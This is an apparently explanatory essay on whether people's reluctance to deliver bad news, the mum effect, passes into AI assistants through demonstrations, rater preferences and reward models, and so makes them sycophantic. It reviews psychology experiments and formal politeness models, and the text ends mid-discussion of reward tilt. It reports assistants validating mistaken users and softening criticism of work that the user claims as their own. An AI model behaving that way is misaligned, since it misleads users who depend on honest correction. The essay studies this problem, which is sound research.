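# Human reluctance to give bad news as a source of sycophancy in AI training

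## How human judgments train a model, and where reluctance to criticize could enter

Sycophancy in an AI assistant means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the case calls for correction or doubt. One possible source is people's tendency to soften or withhold bad news, which psychologists call the mum effect. Companies train assistants partly on answers that people write and partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, so an assistant could learn this tendency and flatter users or correct them too weakly.

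Suppose a user asks an assistant for its opinion of a plan to deliver hot lunches to offices for $9 each, and the plan's own figures put food and delivery at $11. In one answer, the assistant says that every lunch loses $2, that more customers would mean larger losses, and that the plan cannot work until the price or the cost changes. In another, it praises the idea and the market research, and mentions near the end that delivery costs "may be a challenge". The second answer contains no false statement, but a user could easily read it and go on to sign a lease.

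### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard method for training an assistant on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

OpenAI began with a model that could already continue a text and hired about 40 contractors. Part of their work was as demonstrators, writing example answers for the model to imitate. Given the lunch plan, a demonstrator would write the reply that a good assistant ought to give, and training would push the model towards similar replies. If the demonstrator wrote a soft answer, training would push the model towards softness before anyone had compared any answers. The contractors wrote most of the about 13,000 training prompts in the demonstration set themselves.

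Next, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a person called a rater ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 training prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. Researchers call a collection of such judgments preference data. The two replies to the lunch plan form a mixed pair, in which one answer goes along with the user and the other corrects the user.

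A comparison label records only which answer the rater chose, not why. The rater may have picked the soft answer because it was kinder, because it was better laid out, or because he never did the subtraction, and the label would be the same. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. They point out that most raters are paid annotators in managed production systems, and that working conditions may affect their choices.

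The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons. It scores any answer, including those no rater saw. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely raters should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the soft answer won in enough mixed pairs, the reward model may give high scores to gentle praise for a hopeless screenplay, even if the raters only saw feedback on business plans. A reward model has a reward tilt when it scores answers that go along with a mistaken user higher, on average, than answers that correct the user.

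In the last stage, optimization, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the model that imitated the demonstrators. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Nobody reads the answers during this stage, so nobody notices if the assistant's praise for loss-making lunches becomes warmer.

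The instructions to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. In the lunch case, the training rule could favour either answer. The blunt answer is more helpful to someone about to spend their savings, but a rater might take "helpful" to mean "encouraging" and choose the soft one.

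### How much human judgment is left in training

Those figures date from 2022, and some laboratories now use far fewer human labels. When a program can check the result, as with much mathematics and code, developers can reward correct answers without human judgments. For other tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are human preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet.

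According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained judges answers using rubrics, and the developers report needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

The chip maker NVIDIA keeps more of the older arrangement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still includes an RLHF stage, in which a language model acts as the judge in place of a human rater. It reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two replies, then scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA had trained such a judge on a human preference collection called HelpSteer3, part of a public set of roughly 140,000 human preferences, and synthetic safety data. Human raters therefore still shape the assistant indirectly. If they favoured soft answers, the judge could learn to score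 such answers higher.

So the human share varies by laboratory, from a small initial set of annotations at DeepSeek to the main training data for NVIDIA's judge. In both cases, the human labels are used for tasks without a checkable result, such as advice about a business plan. A program can verify that 9 is less than 11 more easily than it can verify that an answer gave that fact enough prominence. Using fewer human labels therefore reduces the influence of human habits on the model but doesn't remove it, and the influence remains in the tasks where flattery is most likely to matter.

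### Sycophancy and the mum effect

Agreement is often right. If the lunches cost $6, praise for the plan might be fair, and a measure that counted all agreement as sycophancy would penalize an assistant for being correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which an assistant validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

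Their grading method assesses whether the user's claim holds up and rates how the reply treats it on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge through neutral and omission to explicit validation. A reply counts as sycophantic when it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. They classify a harsh reply to a sound plan as a different error, inappropriate pushback. Under this scheme, the soft answer to the lunch plan would probably count as implicit validation, and as sycophancy because the plan loses money on every sale.

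Softened criticism overlaps with sycophancy but is a broader category. It includes any negative judgment that the speaker weakens, hedges, surrounds with praise or leaves out. Praising the user's careful research before stating plainly that each lunch loses $2 softens the criticism, but the user still learns what he needs to know. Softening becomes a problem when it removes that information.

Assistants have behaved this way with people's own work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants of the time for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They then added a line such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem" without changing the text under review. The feedback often became more positive, and it became more negative when the user claimed to dislike the text.

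In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term "mum effect" for people's greater reluctance to pass on bad news than good news. Someone who is reticent about all news does not show the effect. *Being the Best Bearer of Bad Tidings* (2007), a review by Sweeny and Shepperd of how people give bad news, cites a study in which 40% of physicians admitted giving patients inaccurate estimates of life expectancy, mostly too optimistic. Sweeny and Shepperd also warn that people who aim to leave the recipient satisfied or less distressed may water down the news.

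This effect applies only loosely to AI training. It concerns messengers, who usually pass on a fact that already exists, such as a test result. A critic has to form a judgment before deciding whether to voice it, and could go wrong at either step. Also, most of the people who supply preference data don't deliver a message to anyone.

### Who is the messenger?

The people whose judgments train a model differ in how directly they deliver bad news. The demonstrator comes closest to giving it to a user directly. He writes the words "your plan loses money on every lunch", addressed to a user, and can easily tone them down. But the demonstration goes into a training set, and the user may never read it. At OpenAI there was often no outside user, since contractors had invented most of the prompts. Experiments can test whether people still soften criticism for a reader who isn't there.

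A paid rater who judges as an outsider chooses between two finished replies to a stranger's request. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer the intention of whoever had written the prompt. The guidelines in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating and testing this sort of training, told raters to use their own judgment and preferences. Neither instruction requires raters to tell anyone anything, so they avoid the period just before and during the telling, when Sweeny and Shepperd report that a news-giver's distress is worst.

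An outside rater might still prefer the soft answer. They may think it more polite, feel sorry for the user, or feel some responsibility for what the assistant later says. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters may favour replies that seem supportive or "face-saving" even when they don't share the user's belief. Such a preference for softness in messages that someone else delivers would resemble the mum effect and might share some of its causes, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

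Some instructions ask raters to judge an answer as if they were the user. In its guidelines for the final InstructGPT evaluations, OpenAI told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would "rather receive" from a customer assistant trying to help with the task. The relevant psychology is then that of hearing bad news about one's own plan. This rule was only a tie-breaker. In the same guidelines, OpenAI ranked truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks and told raters that a good answer to a question with a false premise should refute the premise.

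Users who rate their own chats are the actual recipients of the answers they judge. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, shows another way to collect users' judgments, in which ChatGPT presents two replies and asks the user to choose one. If the owner of the lunch plan prefers the soft answer, he may be hopeful or proud, or he may believe that his plan is good. His preference can't come from reluctance to break bad news, since he is the one receiving it.

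An early and much-used dataset from the AI company Anthropic belongs partly to this group. In Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid crowdworkers wrote messages to a model and chose between two replies to their own message. This is author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The workers were recipients of the answers, but they had often thought up the questions for pay, so they perhaps had less at stake than a real entrepreneur would. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. At one stage about 20 people produced some 80% of the data, so the habits of a few workers could strongly affect it.

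### Four links to test

Sharma and colleagues concluded in 2023 that human preference judgments favouring sycophantic answers were likely part of the cause of sycophancy. That leaves open why people would prefer such answers. The explanation from the mum effect supplies a reason, and it needs four things to be true:

1. People soften criticism when they give it to others.
2. They still do so, or reward others for doing so, when they write or judge for a machine.
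3. Demonstrations and preference data therefore favour softened answers over plain ones.
4. Training amplifies the difference.

The second link looks the most open to doubt, because it applies a finding about people who deliver bad news to raters, who mostly receive it or see it given to someone else. It is also easy to skip, but evidence that people flatter their colleagues and that AI assistants flatter their users does not show that the first leads to the second.

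The third link requires that a preference for softness show up in mixed pairs where the user is wrong, and in enough of them to matter. Requests like the lunch plan may be a small part of the data, since about 4% of prompts in OpenAI's 2022 test set asked for advice. The fourth link depends on the third. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization can magnify a bias in the reward but does not create one, and a reward model that scored corrections higher on average would, at least under light optimization, push the assistant toward correcting users.

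The third and fourth links could also hold even if the first two are irrelevant. Shapira and colleagues name self-agreement as another source of the same tilt. Raters favour the reply that matches their own belief, so a rater who shares the user's mistake will mark the correction down. They conjecture that author-coupled labelling makes this worse. The source of the tilt affects which remedies could work. Anonymity might embolden a rater who saw the $2 loss and disliked how bluntly the answer stated it, but it would not help one who had missed the loss.

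## Experiments on why people withhold bad news

In the 1970 experiment that gave the mum effect its name, Rosen and Tesser had participants overhear a message meant for somebody else. According to *The MUM Effect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, the participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they heard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once about some very good news or, in the other version, some very bad news, and then a man playing Lester walked in.

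*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester he had a phone message, but many didn't say whether the news was good or bad. 82% told him when it was good, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after Lester asked whether they knew anything else. Participants only had to repeat one adjective to tell him. They had no part in whatever had happened at Lester's home, and they didn't have to judge him or his work.

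People seem to withhold bad news mainly from the person it will hurt. In a 1972 follow-up that Head and colleagues also describe, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee had each participant wait with two other people, one of whom was expecting news. The call came while both were out of the room, and then one of them returned. If it was the person concerned, every participant passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. If it was the bystander, 85% told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad.

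Field evidence is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence. Dibble's doctoral dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), cites a 1971 field study by Tesser and colleagues at an agency that aids disabled people. Staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. But a refusal may take longer to write up, which would delay it even if nobody minded sending it.

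In these studies the messenger knew who would get the news. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979) tested messengers who did not, in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*. They "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The cards carried good or bad news for the addressee, some of it important and some trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Because a finder would never meet the addressee and could hardly expect blame, the result suggests that people can treat good and bad news differently even when the recipient is a stranger. But the finders may have had no objection to sending bad news and just thought good news more worth the trouble.

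### Reluctance about bad news or eagerness about good news

Comparing good news with bad news can't separate these two possibilities, so in *Breaking Good and Bad News*, Dibble and Levine (2010) added neutral news. They had 114 participants each report a high, medium or low test score to a stranger.

Dibble's dissertation describes an experiment of the same size and design in more detail. One member of each pair took a bogus test of skill at reading body language. The other, the messenger, typed the answers into a laptop, which displayed a random score between 10 and 90 with a label such as "superior" or "inferior". A camera recorded how long the messenger took to speak. The average was 2.15 seconds for high scores, 2.79 for medium scores and 3.85 for low ones. Messengers afterwards rated their reluctance on a 7-point scale, and the ratings rose from 1.75 to 2.70 to 4.48 as the scores got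 worse.

Since medium scores fell in between on both measures, Dibble and Levine concluded that people are both reluctant to give bad news and eager to give good news. The conclusion is reasonable, though messengers saw medium scores as mildly good news rather than neutral, rating them 4.94 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 7 (good). In the dissertation, Dibble was more cautious and wrote that the data did not clearly favour either direction.

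The two tendencies could produce different faults in an answer. In the lunch plan example from the first section, reluctance might lead a writer to bury the $2 loss, while eagerness might lead him to dwell on the good market research.

A pause of a second or two is also weak evidence of an unwillingness to speak, because bad news may take longer to put into words. Dibble, Wisner and colleagues (2015), in *Hesitation to Share Bad News*, tested this by giving some messengers a script and leaving others to find their own words. Both experiments, with 135 and 138 people, supported the view that the delay is a form of politeness. The second also supported the view that planning a negative message takes time. Some of the delay in earlier studies may therefore have come from composing the message, which a rater who picks between two finished answers doesn't have to do.

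### From passing on news to giving an opinion

A messenger can report a test score and still soften it by giving the recipient a reason not to take it seriously. In another of Dibble's experiments, with 165 pairs of women, one woman in each pair marked her partner's test and told her that she had scored 85% or 30%. Eleven markers, all reporting a low score, questioned whether the test was any good. Over a third of those with bad news teased their partner about it, nearly always when the partner was a friend.

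DePaulo and Bell (1996), in *Truth and Investment*, studied a situation much closer to a critic's. They asked 94 students to look at 19 paintings, pick the two they liked most and the two they liked least, rate those four from 1 to 9, and write down what they liked and disliked about each. The students learned only afterwards that they would discuss the paintings with an art student, who would never see what they had written. During the conversation she claimed that one of the disliked paintings, and one of the liked ones, was her own work or a favourite of hers.

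The students had already written down their opinions, so DePaulo and Bell could compare what each student thought with what he or she said. The students had privately given the disliked paintings that mattered to the artist an average liking of 2.34, but afterwards they reported that they had tried to convey a liking of 3.96. For disliked paintings in which she had no stake, the figures were 2.30 and 3.18. The students softened their opinions of both kinds of painting, but more when the artist cared about the painting.

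Few students lied outright to an artist about her work. When DePaulo and Bell gave no special instructions, 16% told her they liked a painting of hers that they had privately rated among the worst, 40% said they disliked it, and the rest gave no overall verdict. Students also mentioned good points. Across all the disliked paintings, they named an average of 3.84 things they liked and 4.62 they disliked, a nearly even split for work they had rated near the bottom of the scale. They were more willing to criticize other people's paintings, which made their silence about the artist's own work seem like approval.

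DePaulo and Bell explain these tactics with their "defensibility postulate", which holds that people want to leave a kinder impression than the truth would while still being able to deny that they lied. The soft reply to the lunch plan is defensible in the same way.

The softening partly misled listeners. Judges who watched the recordings estimated the students' real liking for the disliked special paintings at 3.84, well above the true figure. They estimated it at 5.98 for the liked special paintings, so they could still tell which ones the students preferred.

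When DePaulo and Bell urged students to be honest and explained that the artists could learn only from honest reactions, 62% said outright that they disliked the artist's special painting, compared with 22% of students asked to be polite and spare her feelings. Students given no instructions fell between the two groups or matched the polite one, both on this measure and in the number of outright lies. Asking for honesty helped a good deal, but over a third of the students asked to be honest still didn't say that they disliked the painting.

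### Protecting oneself or protecting the other person

These results do not establish the motive. A student who praises an ugly painting may want to spare the artist's feelings or to avoid seeming rude. The difference matters for AI training because a rater who will never meet the user has no reputation with them to protect, but could still feel sorry for them.

In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate the motives by varying whether messengers believed the listener could see them. In Dibble's account, participants had to tell a test-taker, who was secretly working with the researchers, that he had done very well or had failed on what they thought was an intelligence test. Only the participants who had to report a failure and believed he could see them were slow to deliver the news. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. If people hesitated because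 hurting someone is painful, hiding them should have made little difference. Bond and Anderson took the hesitation to be a display for the listener's benefit: "lest they seem callous and cruel, people keep mum."

Dibble objects that a barrier between two people may reduce sympathy as well as embarrassment, because people catch each other's feelings partly by seeing each other's faces. He also points out that the pairs were strangers, who have more reason to worry about first impressions and less reason to care about each other. To test this, he compared friends with strangers in an experiment with 165 pairs of women. Markers took about 137 seconds to mark and report a low score and about 100 seconds for a high one. Those with bad news were 14 seconds slower with a stranger than with a friend, as the self-protection account would predict, but a difference that size could easily have arisen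 by chance.

In a 2012 study, Carla Jeffries and Matthew Hornsey had 263 students assess another student's essay about media violence, according to BPS Research Digest's *Who are you protecting when you praise a dud performance?* (2012). Some students expected to give their feedback face to face, some expected the writer to receive it anonymously, and some knew that the writer would never see it.

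Students who expected to meet the writer rated the essay most positively, those giving anonymous feedback were less positive, and those whose ratings the writer would not see were the harshest. But this pattern appeared only among students with low self-liking, who were less inclined to think of themselves as likeable. Students with higher self-liking gave similar ratings in all three conditions.

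The gap between face-to-face and anonymous feedback suggests that critics were protecting themselves, since the writer would read the criticism either way and only the critic's exposure changed. Anonymous feedback was kinder than undelivered feedback by a smaller margin, presumably for the writer's sake, since the critic was safe in both conditions. This kindness had limits, since no group was gentler with writers whom the researchers had described as having low self-esteem.

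The undelivered ratings may also be distorted, though not by reluctance to give bad news. Jeffries and Hornsey suggest that students with low self-esteem may have marked the essay down to feel better about themselves.

Dibble's *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bond and Anderson. Dibble asked undergraduates to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark. The friend needed 75% to graduate on time and had either reached it or missed it. The friend, who didn't know the participant had seen the mark, asked about it in person, by text message or by email. After Dibble excluded people who couldn't recall how the friend had made contact, 309 participants remained.

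On a 7-point scale, reluctance to tell the friend averaged 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Dibble then tested which worries predicted reluctance, holding the others equal. People one standard deviation higher in fear of distressing the friend were about .79 of a standard deviation more reluctant. The equivalent figure for fear of blame was .12, and fear of looking bad did not significantly predict reluctance.

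The .79 probably overstates the role of sympathy. The analysis combined people who had good news with people who had bad news, and someone with news of a pass has no reason to fear distressing a friend. Fear and reluctance would therefore both be higher when the news was bad, even if the fear didn't cause the reluctance. When Dibble instead analyzed people's stated likelihood of sharing the mark, fear of distressing the friend was still the strongest predictor, but its coefficient was only -.29.

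These studies may conflict because they measured different things. Bond and Anderson timed what people did, Jeffries and Hornsey collected feedback that some students expected to deliver, and Dibble asked people how they would feel. Dibble suggests that how reluctant people feel may depend mostly on how bad the news is, while the setting affects what they say. For example, someone could feel terrible about a friend's failure in every setting but visibly hesitate only when the friend is watching.

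Self-reports also have a weakness here, because a person who holds back to seem kind has the same reason to tell a researcher that he was being kind. Dibble's scenario involved a close friend, who already knows the messenger well and is less likely to think him heartless because of one conversation. The friend would also know who had answered in all three versions, so finding no difference between them doesn't show that hiding the messenger's identity would have no effect. An earlier experiment, *Straight Talk* (Sussman and Sproull, 1999), found that messengers distorted bad news less by email.

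The two motives may operate together. According to Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *Just Letting You Know*, Waung and Highhouse suggested in 1997 that people inflate feedback both to avoid conflict and to ease the recipient's discomfort. Abi-Esber and colleagues then looked for a third cause that requires neither fear nor much sympathy.

### Misjudging whether people want criticism

People may withhold criticism because they don't realize how much the other person wants to hear it. Abi-Esber and colleagues first tested this on a university campus. A researcher with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on her face spoke to passers-by and gave them a survey. Of the 155 people who later said they had noticed the mark, four had told her about it. When the others explained why they hadn't, 40% of their comments were about her feelings, such as not wanting to embarrass her, and 37% were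 about themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude. Only 3% mentioned that telling her could have helped.

Five experiments followed, with a total of 1,984 people. In each, one group estimated how much another person wanted constructive feedback, and the other group reported how much they wanted it themselves, on scales that ran up to 10. Abi-Esber and colleagues define constructive feedback as telling someone something specific that they could change for their own good.

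| Experiment | Situation | Critics' estimate | Recipients' own wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined problems at work, such as sweat stains or rude emails | 6.16 | 7.66 |
| 2 | Real mistakes that people recalled | 5.43 | 7.28 |
| 3 | Friends, roommates and couples about to have the conversation | 5.18 | 6.98 |
| 4 | Recalled mistakes that nobody had pointed out | 4.21 | 7.80 |
| 5 | A speaking contest, before the practice speech | 5.24 | 7.25 |

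Critics underestimated the wish for feedback more when the problem mattered more. In the first experiment, their estimates were about 0.8 points too low for minor matters such as a mispronounced name, and about 2.2 points too low for more important ones such as repeated errors in a report. In the second, people who had kept quiet gave lower estimates of that wish (4.40) than people who had spoken up (5.96). A low estimate may discourage people from speaking, or they may play down the other person's wishes afterwards to excuse their silence.

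In the third experiment, 86% of recipients said they would choose to go ahead with the conversation, compared with 48% of critics.

In the two experiments with live conversations, recipients rated the feedback at least as valuable after hearing it as they had expected to, and in the speaking contest they rated it slightly more valuable than expected. This is some evidence that they really wanted criticism and didn't only think they should.

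In the fourth experiment, Abi-Esber and colleagues tried two ways of correcting critics' estimates of how much recipients wanted to know about a mistake. One group imagined that somebody else had told the person, which lowered the critics' own discomfort and raised their estimate from 4.21 to 5.06. Another group imagined having made the mistake themselves and said how much they would have wanted to know, which raised the estimate to 5.75. Recipients reported 7.80, so not having to deliver the criticism closed about a quarter of the gap, and imagining oneself as the recipient closed a little over two-fifths.

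These interventions changed what people believed about a past event. Abi-Esber and colleagues did not test whether they would also make anyone speak up.

In the fifth experiment, one student in each of 102 pairs gave a practice speech, received comments from the other and then gave a final speech. The best final speaker would win $50 and their partner would receive $25, so critics had a reason to give useful comments. Critics also had a form for notes on matters such as eye contact and pace. On average they made 5.5 positive comments, 3.9 negative comments and 3.7 suggestions for improvement, though a suggestion could also count as a positive or negative comment.

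Speakers who received more suggestions improved more, with a correlation of .23, but neither the number of positive comments nor the number of negative comments had a clear relation to improvement. Specific advice, rather than harshness, therefore seems to have helped. The researchers did not control how many suggestions each speaker received, so the link may have another cause. Weaker practice speeches drew more suggestions and perhaps had more room to improve.

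### What this suggests about raters and demonstrators

None of these experiments involved training an AI system, so applying their results to AI training is an inference. That inference depends on which experimental condition each job most resembles.

A paid rater who judges as an outsider is most like the students whose essay ratings went to nobody. The owner of the lunch business will never learn what the rater thought of his plan. If people soften criticism mainly to protect themselves, such a rater has little reason to soften his, and may even be harsh. DePaulo and Bell's students were similarly frank on paper before they knew they would meet the artist. On this evidence, the mum effect in its strict sense should be weak in raters' judgments.

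A demonstrator is closer to the people who deliver criticism, because he has to put it into words for someone. The user won't know who he is, so he resembles the students who gave anonymous feedback more than those who expected a meeting. Anonymity should remove much of his need to protect himself. Some concern for the reader could remain, as it seemed to among the anonymous critics with low self-liking, and the lost postcards suggest that people can feel such concern even for a recipient they don't know. But the postcards were addressed to someone, whereas many of OpenAI's demonstrators were answering prompts that contractors had made up.

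If the inference is right, the mum effect should make people's written demonstrations softer than their ratings. That softness could also persist after the first stage of training, because RLHF penalizes the assistant for moving far from the model trained to imitate the demonstrations.

The comparison is weakest for raters because they judge someone else's reply to an essay, while the students judged the essay itself. A rater may think the lunch plan hopeless and still prefer the reply that says so gently. The closest experimental case is the group that Abi-Esber and colleagues asked to imagine another person delivering the criticism. They had less discomfort to avoid but still underestimated how much the recipient wanted to know. A rater with no reluctance of his own could make the same mistake and choose the gentler reply because he believes the user would prefer it.

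OpenAI's tie-break rule, which asked evaluators which output they would "rather receive", resembles the exercise that improved critics' estimates most, so it might favour plain answers. But the recipients in these experiments were thinking about mistakes they already accepted as mistakes. A rater who imagines being the hopeful owner of a plan may also adopt the owner's belief that the plan is sound, and would then see a correction as an error.

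## Formal models of softened speech and of what training does with it

The experiments show that people soften criticism, but not how much of that softening a trained AI model would learn. Two formal models each address part of that question. One describes how a speaker chooses words when the truth is unwelcome, which is close to a demonstrator's task. The other starts with raters' choices between finished answers and derives how training on those choices affects the AI model.

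### Why a terrible cake is "not amazing"

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, treat politeness as a compromise between informing the listener, pleasing him, and giving him a good impression of oneself. Suppose a man has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tastes, and she privately gives it the lowest possible rating. Each phrase w that she could use has a total value, or utility:

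U(w) = ω₁ · inform(w, s) + ω₂ · please(w) + ω₃ · present(w, φ) − cost(w)

Here s is her true rating of the cake, and the weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ set how much each aim counts. The other terms are as follows:

- inform(w, s) is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true rating after hearing the phrase. It reaches its maximum, zero, when the phrase leaves him certain of the truth.
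- please(w) is the rating that the listener expects after hearing the phrase. Yoon and colleagues assume that his pleasure rises in direct proportion to it.
- present(w, φ) is the logarithm of the probability that the listener credits the speaker with the mix of motives she wants to show. The number φ describes that mix, from 0 for someone who cares only about kindness to 1 for someone who cares only about information.
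- cost(w) rises with the number of words.

The speaker usually picks the phrase with the highest utility. She chooses phrase w with probability proportional to exp(α · U(w)), where U(w) is the phrase's utility, and a larger α makes her choices more consistent.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without the cost term and gives the example of a one-star cake that people describe as "not amazing". The first two aims alone partly explain that phrase. Yoon and colleagues asked a separate group whether each adjective fitted work that deserved zero, one, two or three hearts. A computer formalization of their study, also titled *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, lists 49 people's answers. All 49 accepted "terrible" for work worth zero hearts, and 26 accepted it for one heart.

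Those answers are enough to calculate what a listener who takes words literally would infer. The last column below is only an illustration, calculated with weights of 0.45 on informing and 0.55 on pleasing, and without appearance or cost.

| Phrase | Probability the listener gives to the true rating (zero hearts) | Hearts the listener expects | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 64% | 0.38 | 0.01 |
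| "not amazing" | 34% | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| "amazing" | 2% | 2.79 | −0.28 |

"Terrible" is informative but unpleasant, and "amazing" is pleasant but almost useless to someone who wants to know how good his cake is. "Not amazing" rules out only the top rating, so the listener still thinks the worst rating quite likely but can also hope for one or two hearts. With these figures, "not amazing" is the best choice when the speaker's weight on informing is between about 0.38 and 0.49. A speaker who puts more weight on informing would say "terrible", and one who puts more on kindness would say "amazing".

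The phrase has only a small lead, though, and it is one word longer, so even a modest penalty for length would cancel that lead. A speaker who cares how she appears has another reason to choose it. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the model, explains that the listener notices the blunt word the speaker avoided. He can conclude both that the work was bad and that she didn't want to hurt him. "Terrible" would have made her look uninterested in his feelings, and "amazing" would have left him wondering whether she was just being nice.

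### What people chose, and the weights behind it

To test the full model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States short stories in which one character asks another for an opinion on a poem, a presentation or something similar. Each story included the second character's private rating and her goal of being informative, kind or both. Participants chose what she would say from eight phrases, made by combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

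When the work was worst and the character wanted to be both informative and kind, people favoured "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad". They used more negation for bad work when the character had both goals than when it had only one. Only the model with all three aims reproduced the strong preference for these phrases. It explained 97% of the variation in choices, while a version without the aim of pleasing explained 96%. But a comparison that penalizes needless flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000.

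So people preferred a slightly different phrase from the one in the cake example. The same thing had happened in 2017, when the first simulations of the model favoured "wasn't amazing" but participants preferred "wasn't terrible". In a pilot study, Yoon and colleagues found that listeners took both phrases to mean about two hearts out of five, so the choice between them may make little difference to what the listener learns.

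The preference for "not terrible" also depends on how the model specifies the meanings of the adjectives. Yoon and colleagues treated these meanings as uncertain and estimated them along with everything else. The formalization of *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* instead used the raw proportions of people who accepted each word, and its model no longer clearly preferred "not terrible" to "terrible" for the worst work.

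Murthy and colleagues quote the human estimates as a baseline for language models, to which they fit the same formula:

| Goal given to the speaker | Weight on informing | Weight on pleasing | Weight on appearance | Weight on information that the speaker projects (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

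The weight on pleasing was 0.31 when the speaker was supposed to be kind but only 0.02 when she was supposed to be informative, while the weight on appearance stayed large throughout. A weight of 0.62 doesn't mean that appearance drove 62% of the choices, because the three aims have different units. One is a number of hearts and the others are logarithms of probabilities. Appearance can also favour harshness, since in the model a speaker who wants to look purely honest speaks more harshly than one who simply wants to inform.

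These estimates are especially relevant to demonstrators, who write words for an assistant to say. The participants also chose words for somebody else, and they never met the person asking for an opinion. They still softened the words when the instructions asked for kindness as well as information. This is some evidence that people will write softened criticism on behalf of another speaker. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for a machine, because the speaker in each story was a person talking to an acquaintance, and participants may have been reporting how such conversations usually go.

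The choice of eight phrases is also narrow. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) collected 1,248 open-ended replies to the same scenarios from people and language models. Of the 527 that evaluated the work with an adjective, as the eight phrases do, only 35 (6.6%) used negation, mostly for poor work. When the work was poor, the language models often paired a compliment with a suggestion, which resembles the soft reply about the lunch plan more than "not terrible" does. Yoon and colleagues' weights describe a real conflict of aims, but they can't predict how a demonstrator would word a full paragraph of feedback.

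### From raters' choices to scores

Outside raters choose between finished answers and never meet the user, so the third aim in the model, looking good to the listener, should matter less to them.

Zhao and Hawkins also collected choices of this sort. They showed 156 evaluators the same scenarios, including the speaker's private rating, and asked them to pick between replies. When people had written both replies, evaluators picked the one written for the true rating over one written for a different rating about 71% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain the evaluators' preferences, but guess that some evaluators overlooked the rating and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

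Developers turn such choices into a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each answer a score r and relates the scores of answers A and B to the probability that raters prefer A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Turned around, the formula gives the difference in scores that a set of choices implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

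The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. It is 0 when raters split evenly, 0.20 when 55% choose A, 1.10 when 75% do and 4.6 when 99% do.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects them. For a given prompt, they measure rater bias as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The average covers every mixed pair of answers the model might give, with each pair weighted by how often the model would produce those two answers.

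If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the difference in scores within each pair equals that pair's log-odds. Averaged over all mixed pairs, this difference is the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting answers, which is the reward tilt for the prompt. The rater bias therefore equals the reward tilt in this ideal case. Comparisons between two soft answers don't show whether raters prefer softness to correction.

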